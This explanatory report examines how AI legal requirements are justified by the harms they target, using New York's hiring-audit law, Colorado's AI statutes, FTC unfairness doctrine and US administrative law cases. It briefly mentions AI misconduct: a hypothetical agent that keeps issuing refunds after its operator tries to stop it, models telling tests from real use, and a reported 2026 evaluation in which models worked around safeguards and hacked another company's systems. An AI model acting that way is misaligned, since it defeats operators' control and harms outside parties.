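# Justifying AI Safety Requirements by the Harms They Address, and Whether They Extend to Catastrophic Risk

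## What does it mean to justify an AI requirement by the harm it addresses?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) largely by placing legal duties, or *requirements*, on the people and companies that build, sell or use it. A developer may have to test a model before release. An employer may have to commission an audit of the software that ranks job applicants, and a firm that runs a powerful model may have to guard it against theft or report accidents to a regulator. Requirements cost money and delay products, and some oblige firms to open their records, so officials who propose one normally explain its purpose, usually by naming a harm it should reduce, such as fraud, discrimination, criminal misuse of a model, or deaths on a large scale.

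These harms differ a great deal. Fraud and discrimination already happen to identifiable people, whom a court can in principle compensate. They are *ordinary harms* in the sense that they are familiar, however severe they are. A *catastrophic risk* is the chance that a single event, or one chain of events, will cause mass casualties or enormous damage (legislators set their own numerical thresholds). A rule that a legislature adopted to address an ordinary harm may do nothing about catastrophe, and the argument that persuaded the legislature may not apply to catastrophic risk either. Testing this requires knowing what a complete argument for a requirement contains.

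### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety science, the discipline behind safety standards for cars and industrial equipment, has long defined "harm" narrowly, as damage to human health, property and the environment (Fearnley and Habli, 2025, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drafted a definition of an "AI incident" with a broader list of harms, which includes human rights violations alongside injury, property damage and the disruption of critical infrastructure (techUK, *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*). The OECD's list would therefore cover a woman who loses a job because of her sex, a case that a traditional safety engineer would treat as peripheral.

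A *hazard* is a potential harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* distinguishes an AI incident, in which harm results, from an "AI hazard", in which it could have resulted. If a hospital's triage software mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, the event is a hazard if a nurse notices the mistake and an incident if the patient goes home and dies.

*Risk* brings in likelihood. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity, a definition that appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The definition gives no formula for combining them. The simplest is multiplication:

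expected loss = probability × severity

In an invented example, scammers with cloned voices take €1,000 each from 10,000 people a year, an expected loss of €10 million. A one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a disaster that costs €1 trillion has the same expected loss. The police can count scams, but nobody has records that give the probability of the disaster. Multiplication also suits some harms badly even when records exist. The AI Act covers risks to fundamental rights, and *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* notes a tension in this, since "risk" implies a quantity while an injury to a right calls for qualitative judgement.

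No requirement eliminates all risk. Fearnley and Habli adopt a definition of safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk, and they stress that there is no universal standard for what is acceptable. Industries set different levels, and they make value judgements in doing so. An argument for a requirement is therefore partly about facts and partly about how much risk the public should continue to bear.

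### The steps of a complete justification

Pointing to a harm does not by itself justify a duty. Suppose a legislature wants employers to hire an independent auditor who checks their recruitment software for bias. A complete justification has five steps:

1. There is a harm worth preventing. Here, qualified people lose jobs because of their sex or race.
2. A causal path leads from AI to the harm. The software learns from past hiring decisions and marks down applicants on grounds that correlate with sex or race.
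3. The duty interrupts that path. The auditor finds the pattern, and the employer must correct it or stop using the software.
4. The cost is in proportion to the harm. The audit takes money, time and access to records, but the employer can go on hiring.
5. The body that imposes the duty has the authority to do so, for instance under a statute on employment discrimination.

The causal path needs the most detail, because the design of the duty depends on it. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, considers an applicant whom an AI system has rejected for such reasons. The system may have discriminated without anyone instructing it to, and if it gives no rationale, she cannot see that it did. She would normally bear the burden of proof but have no evidence to meet it, so a right to complain would miss most cases. An auditor who can see all the decisions together could notice a gap that no single applicant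 could. Suppose the software passes 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 200 women (18%). This gap does not prove discrimination, since the two groups may have differed in relevant experience, but it shows the auditor where to look. If the law required only measurement and let the employer carry on unchanged, the software could still cause the same harm.

The AI Act is organised around proportion. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the higher an application's risk, the stricter the regulation, so spam filters and computer games face few duties or none. A justification can fail on cost even when the rest of it is sound. A bias audit would be hard to defend if it cost a small firm more than the firm spends on recruitment in a year, even if the bias were real.

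### Sorting harms by cause and by scale

The cause of a harm matters because a duty has to act on it. *Misuse* is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. In a *malfunction*, the system fails at its task, for example by inventing a fact or writing faulty code. *Loss of control* means that a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user in ways they cannot readily stop. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, treats loss of control as one kind of malfunction. Separating it from other malfunctions is useful in practice because testing, the usual remedy for malfunctions, is less reliable when control is in doubt. The same report notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

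Discriminatory decisions also need a separate category. Deepak P. argues that a biased rejection is not clearly a failure of quality control or a breach of security. The software may do exactly what its makers asked, and the fault is that it fits poorly with what the public considers fair.

Three of the four causes can produce both ordinary and catastrophic harm, as the following examples show. Discriminatory decisions are the exception.

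| Cause | Ordinary harm | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A cloned voice in a telephone scam | Help with a biological weapon |
| Malfunction | Misleading advice to one customer | Failure of a system that runs critical infrastructure |
| Discriminatory decisions | An applicant rejected because of her sex | No clear case |
| Loss of control | An agent that keeps issuing refunds after its operator tries to stop it | Systems that nobody can bring back under control |

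Misuse spans the widest range of harms. A thief who imitates a daughter's voice to get money from her parents and a group that consults a model about a pathogen are both misusing AI. Some measures, such as refusing certain requests or watching for suspicious accounts, might hinder both, but the two harms come about in different ways. The thief needs a convincing voice and a telephone, while the group needs expertise and materials. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how much material barriers still hinder such groups.

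Discrimination has no entry because of how catastrophic risk is defined. Bias across a whole labour market could injure millions of people, but it would do so through countless separate decisions rather than in one event. However, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, regard many of the catastrophes that researchers fear, such as permanent political disempowerment through the erosion of democracy, as scaled-up versions of familiar social harms.

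Public bodies sometimes sort AI harms by cause rather than scale. When the United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave it a remit that ran from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", The Independent reported. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, removed bias from the institute's focus but kept fraud and child sexual abuse alongside chemical and biological weapons. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that his department handled bias elsewhere (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Ministers had sorted mainly by cause, keeping crime and security threats of any size. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also sorts by cause but selects the opposite kind, defining safety as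 the avoidance of *unintended* harm, from immediate failures to threats to human existence.

### Three ways in which a rule may extend to another harm

Suppose someone proposes to count the bias audit among a country's defences against biological weapons. Asking whether the audit "extends" that far combines three questions with separate answers.

*Legal reach* is whether a rule's wording and the authority behind it cover the other harm. The imagined law obliges employers to examine software that ranks applicants. A company that trains a general-purpose model is not using a hiring tool, and a regulator whose statute concerns employment discrimination has no power to make that company test its model for knowledge of pathogens. Lawmakers can extend a rule's legal reach by amending its text. If the legislature had authorised audits of "AI systems for risks to the public", for example, the law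 might well cover a biological test.

*Protective effect* is whether compliance lowers the other harm, and no amendment can create that effect. The auditor compares pass rates and the employer corrects the ranking. Neither act changes what information a model will provide about growing a virus, or who can get it. Even if the vendor built the hiring tool on a general-purpose model that could provide dangerous information, the auditor would see only how the tool ranks applicants. Developers who worry about weapons use different measures. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

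Some measures act on a cause that two harms share. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text they were trained on. A developer who filters that text to reduce hate speech might also remove some bomb-making material. This would be a *co-benefit*, a reduction in a harm other than the one that prompted the measure. Its size depends on the filter, since one that removes text containing slurs would leave in a chemistry manual.

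*Sufficiency of the reason* is whether the reason accepted for a rule against one harm also justifies the burdens needed to prevent another. Preventing the unfair rejection of job applicants justifies an audit fee and some access to records. Serious protection against weapons could mean delaying a model's release, vetting its customers or monitoring what they ask. Few people would accept those burdens just to stop recruitment software from favouring men. Anyone defending them has to point to the deaths that weapons could cause, and show that the model adds to what an attacker could already do. Likewise, fear of an engineered epidemic does not justify charging a shopkeeper for an audit of a tool that sorts CVs.

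For the bias audit, the answer is therefore no in all three senses. For other rules, the answer can differ between senses. A broadly worded statute can cover a harm that compliance does nothing to reduce. Developers who voluntarily filter training data may reduce a harm that their country's laws don't cover. A duty that is lawful and effective against catastrophe may still be too weakly justified for the burden it imposes.

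### Which harms "AI safety" covers

Legislators and companies often call a duty a "safety requirement" without saying which harm they mean, and researchers disagree about what the phrase covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the main alternatives. Under what they call the Safety Conception, AI safety includes any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including bias and loss of privacy. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harm from future systems.

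Usage has moved between the two senses. *Alignment and safety part one*, an undated essay by a founding research director of the UK institute, traces the term to about 2015, when people worried about human extinction adopted it partly to gain legitimacy by including problems such as self-driving car crashes. It has since become shorthand for extinction risk again, though it still covers other concerns. Politicians have favoured the broad sense. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice president, speaking in November 2023 of "the full spectrum of AI risk".

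Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception on two grounds. First, they argue that it explains what unites the field, since most of the technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as making a model robust to hostile inputs help prevent harms of any size. Second, they expect it to prevent more harm, because funders and officials would judge each project on its merits. Under the Catastrophic Conception, work on present systems counts only if it can be shown to reduce future catastrophe. Showing this requires the additional premise that lessons from today's models will hold for later ones, and the researchers who state that premise tend to be those who already accept the catastrophic view.

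One worry is that catastrophic risk would then receive less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first wherever working on it would reduce harm more than working on other risks. They suspect that working on it would not reduce harm more. Their reply assumes that someone can compare these reductions. A funder can count frauds but not disasters that have never happened, so a funder who tries to judge on merit may still favour harms with records.

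Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, add a political reason to define AI safety broadly. If people come to equate safety with preventing extinction, those who doubt that extinction is likely may resist safety measures altogether.

Defining safety broadly also has drawbacks. Fearnley and Habli describe "concept creep", the gradual widening of a term for harm. By the standards of safety science, social injustice, human extinction and everyday emotional wellbeing are all recent additions to "safety". Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether this change is progress or decline, but they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word stops being useful in practice. They also cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared the broad usage to making the US agency for physical safety at work responsible for discrimination and lay-offs too.

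The choice of conception determines what a requirement's defenders have to prove. Under the Safety Conception, the bias audit is already a safety requirement, and its supporters need to show only that it reduces bias at a reasonable cost. Under the Catastrophic Conception, they would have to connect it to some future disaster, which they cannot do. But the broad sense of "safety" can also hide a gap in an argument. A legislator can open a speech on AI safety with figures for fraud and close it with a duty that only the prospect of mass casualties could justify. Because both are called safety, listeners can miss that the fraud figures don't support the duty.

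Fearnley and Habli point to the *safety case* as a guard against this. Companies in sectors such as transport and energy write safety cases to argue, in a structured way and with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. As the meaning of safety widens, Fearnley and Habli expect that these companies will have to specify which harms they considered, how they reduced those harms to an acceptable level, and for whom.

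## How do existing rules tie duties to fraud, discrimination and other familiar harms?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of software that employers and employment agencies use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the city was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Like several other laws, Local Law 144 imposes a duty because of a harm, in this case discrimination, but a regulator can prove a breach without proving that anyone suffered that harm.

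### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

The harm is discrimination by software that ranks or rejects job applicants, and the city chose to address it mainly through public disclosure. If applicants can see how a tool treats different groups, they can avoid employers that use a biased one, and employers have a reason to buy fairer software.

An employer that uses a covered tool has three duties. It must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The auditor may not have helped to develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city's rule, which AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) reproduces, also prescribes the calculation. The auditor works out the selection rate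 for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, and then divides:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the earlier example, the software passed 30% of men and 18% of women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This rule of thumb does not settle whether an employer broke the law, but a ratio of 0.6 would normally prompt an investigation.

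When a tool gives scores instead of passing or rejecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss large differences among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

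The employer whose ratio is 0.6 has not breached Local Law 144. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require anyone to correct a biased tool. An employer breaches it by using the tool without a recent audit, failing to publish the summary, or failing to notify candidates, and the penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A woman rejected by the software would have to sue under discrimination law. The published ratio might help her case, which gives employers a reason not to publish it. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more.

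Employers can also largely control whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, a firm that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and the interview and references 30% each, needs an audit, while a firm using the same software doesn't need one if it gives the interview 40% and the score and references 30% each.

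### What is known about compliance with Local Law 144

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample leaned towards professional jobs because it came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates.

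An outsider cannot tell from these figures whether the other employers broke the law. They might use no such software, have decided that their software falls outside the definition, or be ignoring the law. The researchers called this situation "null compliance". They wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One firm reported that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, which suggests that the law changed at least one employer's behaviour.

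Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If employers publish mainly the favourable results, the public record will understate the bias.

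In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because a single audit reports ratios for many groups, and one low ratio is enough to count it. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

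Gerchick and colleagues had less confidence in the audits themselves. In some, the auditor had used artificial test data, including scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats real applicants. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Suppose another 50 people had applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, women's selection rate would fall from 36 in 200 to 36 in 250 (14.4%), and the impact ratio from 0.6 to 0.48. If the software passed all 50 women instead, their rate would rise to 86 in 250 (34.4%) and the ratio to 1.15. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the real audits. Under the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If applicants with missing data had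 the same mix of groups as the rest, the share was 28%.

The city has done little to find the gaps. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Department officials also had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

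Enforcement may now become stricter. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it, or made it harder to monitor. No law requires employers to publish the same ratios for human recruiters, so applicants who avoid a tool cannot know whether they would do better with a person.

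### Colorado's retreat from a duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's legislature first tried to regulate discrimination directly. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, covered systems that are a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Companies would have had a duty to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", according to Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*. A company that used such a system would also have needed a risk management policy and an impact assessment, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). An employer that had never checked its software for bias would clearly have had trouble meeting these duties, even if it had posted notices.

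That Act never came into force. Industry criticised it, legislators postponed its start date from February to June 2026, and a federal lawsuit challenged it on constitutional grounds. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, the state senate's majority leader, told CBS News that the original Act "was pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

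The replacement, SB 26-189 (the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act), mostly requires companies to disclose and explain their use of software in decisions. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), a company must notify people before software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to describe the decision, the software's role and the personal data used. They can correct wrong data and ask for review by a trained person with the power to overrule the software. The developer must supply the documentation companies need to meet these duties.

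If a hiring tool rejects a woman after misreading her employment dates, the new Act lets her find out and have them corrected. But if her data are accurate and the tool favours men, the employer can comply in full by promptly telling her how it reached the decision and offering a review. The state attorney general proves a breach by showing that the notice was missing, late or inadequate. Each violation counts as a deceptive trade practice and can carry a penalty of up to $20,000. Discrimination remains unlawful under other statutes, and the new Act includes rules for dividing fault between developer and user when someone sues.

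The Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), in October 2026 the Colorado Department of Law was still revising the rules on when software "materially influences" a decision, and enforcement depended on pending litigation involving the AI company xAI. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even this version. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the Act exempts many of the organisations most likely to use such software and that individuals cannot sue under it.

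Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions where the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. An employer whose tool has that effect is in breach no matter how good its paperwork is. This ties the duty closely to the harm it is meant to prevent, but the person bringing the case must prove discrimination.

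### Intimate images and chatbots

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, deals with the publication of sexual images of people without their consent. It covers both real photographs and convincing AI-generated ones because the humiliation is much the same. The Act has two parts, with different standards of proof. Anyone who knowingly publishes such an image can go to prison, but if the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the publisher intended or caused harm. Online platforms have a separate duty to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

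The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Its lawyers need to show that a valid request arrived on, say, Monday morning and that the image was still online on Thursday. They do not have to measure anyone's distress. The duty also addresses the cause of the harm directly, because removing an image stops people from seeing it on that platform. But it depends on the victim finding the image, and it does not cover copies that people have already saved.

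It is less certain whether chatbots that imitate people cause the harms attributed to them. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.ai, which runs a role-playing chatbot, after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user, died by suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement doesn't determine whether the chatbot caused his death, but cases like this have led legislators to look for points where an operator could intervene.

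Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, also due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is software, estimate users' ages, protect minors, respond to users in crisis and file an annual report, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). It also bars operators from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's. If a chatbot tells a depressed teenager that it is a therapist, the transcript is enough to prove the breach, even if the teenager comes to no harm.

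The Act also covers more than its purpose suggests. Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026) observes that the drafters plainly had companion apps and products for teenagers in mind, but that a mortgage company's virtual assistant also fits the definition. The company would have to prepare for users in crisis, although few people form an attachment to a mortgage assistant. A duty defined by the technology will often apply where the harm is rare.

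### Deception and unfairness

The FTC can also act against harms that no AI statute mentions, because the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, whatever technology a company uses. Unfairness and deception have separate tests.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to show that anyone lost money. If a company advertises that it verifies consent for every voice it clones, but verifies none, it has probably deceived its customers. New York City has proposed applying the same idea to chatbots. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes an October 2026 proposal that would make it a deceptive or unconscionable practice not to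 disclose promptly that a customer is dealing with an automated system.

The unfairness test is closer to a complete justification for a requirement, because it makes the FTC argue about costs. Congress wrote it into the Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

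A hypothetical company clones any voice from a 30-second recording without checking whether the speaker agreed. Scammers use it to imitate people's children and take $1,000 each from 2,000 victims a year. The $2 million total is a substantial injury, because the FTC can count a modest harm to many people as substantial. The company would object that the scammers caused the injury, but in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) a federal appeals court rejected a similar defence from a business that created cheques for customers without properly checking that they controlled the bank accounts. The FTC has been less consistent about AI tools. In 2024 it accused Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate fake customer reviews, of an unfair practice, but it set aside the resulting order in December 2025.

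The victims probably could not reasonably have avoided the loss, though the company might argue that they should have hung up and called their child back. They never dealt with the company, and they heard a convincing voice begging them for help. The child could not have done much either, short of never letting anyone record their voice.

Weighing the benefits is the hardest part, because voice cloning has real uses, such as restoring a familiar voice to someone who has lost the ability to speak. But the practice in question is selling it without a consent check, so the FTC does not have to show that the world would be better without voice cloning. The relevant benefit is what the company and its honest customers save by not having a check. Suppose a check would cost them $300,000 a year. If it prevented half the fraud, it would save victims $1 million, and the FTC would have a strong case.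 If scammers moved to a rival's product and the check prevented only 5% of the fraud, it would save victims $100,000, less than it cost. The outcome therefore depends on how much fraud the check would prevent, which the FTC would have to estimate from evidence about how scammers behave.

### Why these duties are comparatively easy to justify

Anyone who proposes a rule against any of these harms can point to victims. A legislator can meet the rejected applicant, the woman in a fake image and the parents who paid a scammer. Many of the harms are also frequent enough to count. Selection rates are calculated from hundreds of applicants at a time, and banks and police forces keep records of fraud. These records are incomplete, as the missing data in New York's audits show, but officials can improve them by collecting more data.

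The wrongs are also older than AI. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out that federal employment discrimination law already applies to automated decisions in every state, with no AI statute needed. New York's council had to argue only that software makes it harder to see when applicants are rejected because of their race, which people already agreed was wrong. There are established remedies too. A court can order an employer to pay compensation or a scammer to return money, and a platform can delete an image. When a legislature sets a penalty, it can compare it with what the victims lose.

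*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems built for one kind of decision, such as hiring, lending or screening tenants, share risks to fairness, transparency and accountability, so one set of principles can cover them. Wang and colleagues see no common regulatory objective across the uses of a general-purpose model, which might write both children's stories and legal documents. Regulators who target the model itself tend to use its size or the computation used to train it, which are easy to measure but poor indicators of most harms. This argument is strongest against a rule meant to address every harm a model might cause. A legislature concerned about one harm, such as help with a biological weapon, would have a single objective, though it would still need a good way to identify which models could provide that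 help.

When a harm has known victims, is well documented and has long been a legal wrong, it is easy to justify state action to prevent it, but a particular duty may still fail to do so. New York's city council, for example, had an excellent reason to act against discrimination, but the effect of the law it passed is still unknown.

### Building AI law on protected interests

A legal scholar has proposed organising the whole field around harm. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, which appeared in 2026, carries the proposal, under the motto "follow the harm". Its target is the patchwork of rules for particular technologies, such as the Take It Down Act. Legislators would start instead from the interests that AI can threaten and derive duties for everyone in a position to protect them. The proposal lists four such interests and allows for others:

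- privacy, when a system improperly collects, processes or discloses personal information;
- autonomy, when it manipulates people's choices or encourages unhealthy dependence;
- equality, when it discriminates or reinforces bias;
- safety, when it causes physical, psychological or security harm.

Rules of this kind would not go out of date when the technology changed. A duty to protect autonomy would apply to manipulative chatbots and to whatever replaces them. The duty could also be narrower where the risk is lower. The mortgage assistant creates little risk of unhealthy dependence, so its operator might have to do less than the operator of a companion app.

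The proposal can cover harms that have not yet occurred, because an interest exists before anyone violates it. People have an interest in not dying in an engineered epidemic, whether or not there has ever been one. The scholar opens with an example in which security failed without a disaster. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models worked around their safeguards and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A legislature that started from the interest in safety could use that event to justify a duty to contain such evaluations better.

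But naming an interest leaves open how much protection it deserves when the threat is uncertain. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, the interest in safety would equally support a short questionnaire for developers and a ban on releasing the model. Choosing between them requires judging how likely the disaster is and how much each measure would reduce that likelihood. The unfairness test has the same difficulty, because the words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before an injury happens but still require it to show that the injury is likely, and a catastrophe can be worth preventing even when it is improbable.

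*Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (National Law Review, 2026) describes two groups of state laws, one for the catastrophic risks of the most advanced models and another for particular uses such as companion chatbots and deepfakes. So far, state legislatures have not derived both kinds of duty from one list of interests. Someone who justifies requirements by the harms they address could defend both groups on safety grounds, but would need different evidence for each.

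## Can legal authority given for one kind of harm be used against another?

Existing law often doesn't mention a new danger. Passing a new law can take years, so regulators look for a power that a legislature granted for another purpose. US officials have done this twice with the most capable AI models. In 2023 President Biden used a Korean War statute about military supplies to make developers report on their models, and in 2026 the FTC began investigating AI laboratories under its consumer protection powers.

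In the United States, whether officials may use legal authority given for one kind of harm against another depends largely on three Supreme Court doctrines about federal agencies. These doctrines grew out of disputes over company shares, fishing boats and power plants.

### What US courts require of an agency

An agency has to defend a decision with the reasons it gave when it made that decision. The Supreme Court set this rule in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought some of its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering how to reorganise the company. The SEC refused to let the managers exchange those shares on the same terms as other owners, citing earlier court decisions on managers' duties. The Court found that those decisions did not support the order. The SEC might have justified the order as a safeguard under its own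 statute, but it had made no findings to that effect, so the Court did not uphold it.

The SEC then reached the same result for reasons drawn from the statute and its own experience, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. The justices explained that a court must judge such a decision "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency", and that the agency must state those grounds clearly enough that nobody has to guess.

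Suppose a consumer agency requires AI companies to verify their customers' identities and gives fraud as its only reason, but a court finds the evidence on fraud too weak. The agency's lawyers cannot then defend the rule by arguing that it would also hinder terrorists who want help with a pathogen. The agency would have to adopt the rule again with terrorism among its stated reasons, and show that its statute lets it act on that reason.

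Congress has more freedom. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal statutes on grounds other than those Congress stated. If Congress itself had imposed the identity checks to reduce fraud, government lawyers could usually defend them as a precaution against terrorism. Courts are stricter about laws that restrict speech or treat people differently by race or sex, and often look for the legislature's actual purpose. Developers might invoke this stricter review against a duty to publish information about their models.

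An agency that gives the right reason for a rule still needs a statute that covers it, and since 2024 agencies have had less say over what their statutes cover. In the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing businesses challenged a federal rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The statute allowed the government to put observers on boats but was unclear about who should pay in that fishery. For forty years courts had followed the *Chevron* framework, which required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that judges must now interpret such statutes themselves.

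The consumer agency could once have argued that "injury to consumers" might reasonably include deaths in an epidemic, and a judge who preferred a narrower reading might still have had to accept the agency's. Since *Loper Bright*, the agency has to persuade the judge that its reading is the best one. Its expertise may help, and Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency. If the agency does persuade the court, a later administration cannot easily abandon that reading.

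The third doctrine concerns large new uses of old powers. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base certain limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually taken this to mean equipment or practices at each plant. In 2015 it based limits on a national shift in electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. It expected coal's share of generation to fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress had not given the agency this power.

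The Court reasoned that in "extraordinary cases" an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. Lawyers call this the *major questions doctrine*. The Court gave weight to the rule's economic and political importance, the EPA's reliance on a little-used provision, and Congress's repeated refusal to enact a similar scheme. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan objected that Congress uses broad words so that agencies can deal with problems it has not foreseen.

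Presidents face similar scrutiny. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers statute does not authorise tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine.

### The mercury rule for power plants

The closest precedent for defending a rule by citing a harm other than the one it targets is a long dispute about mercury. Coal contains traces of mercury, which power plants release when they burn it. The mercury settles in lakes and rivers and accumulates in fish. If a pregnant woman eats enough contaminated fish, the mercury can damage her child's developing brain.

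In 1990 Congress told the EPA to regulate hazardous air pollutants from power plants, including mercury, if the agency found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA set limits in 2012. It estimated that they would cost $9.6 billion a year and that reducing hazardous pollutants would bring measurable benefits of $4 million to $6 million a year. The estimated costs were 1,600 to 2,400 times those benefits.

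But the equipment that captures hazardous pollutants also removes sulphur dioxide and fine particles, which contribute to heart and lung disease. The EPA expected the rule to prevent between 4,200 and 11,000 premature deaths a year, nearly all of them by reducing these other pollutants. These co-benefits brought the total estimated benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year, far more than the rule's cost, while the benefits from reducing the targeted pollutants alone were far below it.

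Industry groups and 23 states sued. The EPA had decided that regulation was "appropriate" without considering cost, which it left until later, when it set the limits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was unreasonable. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that it is not even rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in benefits.

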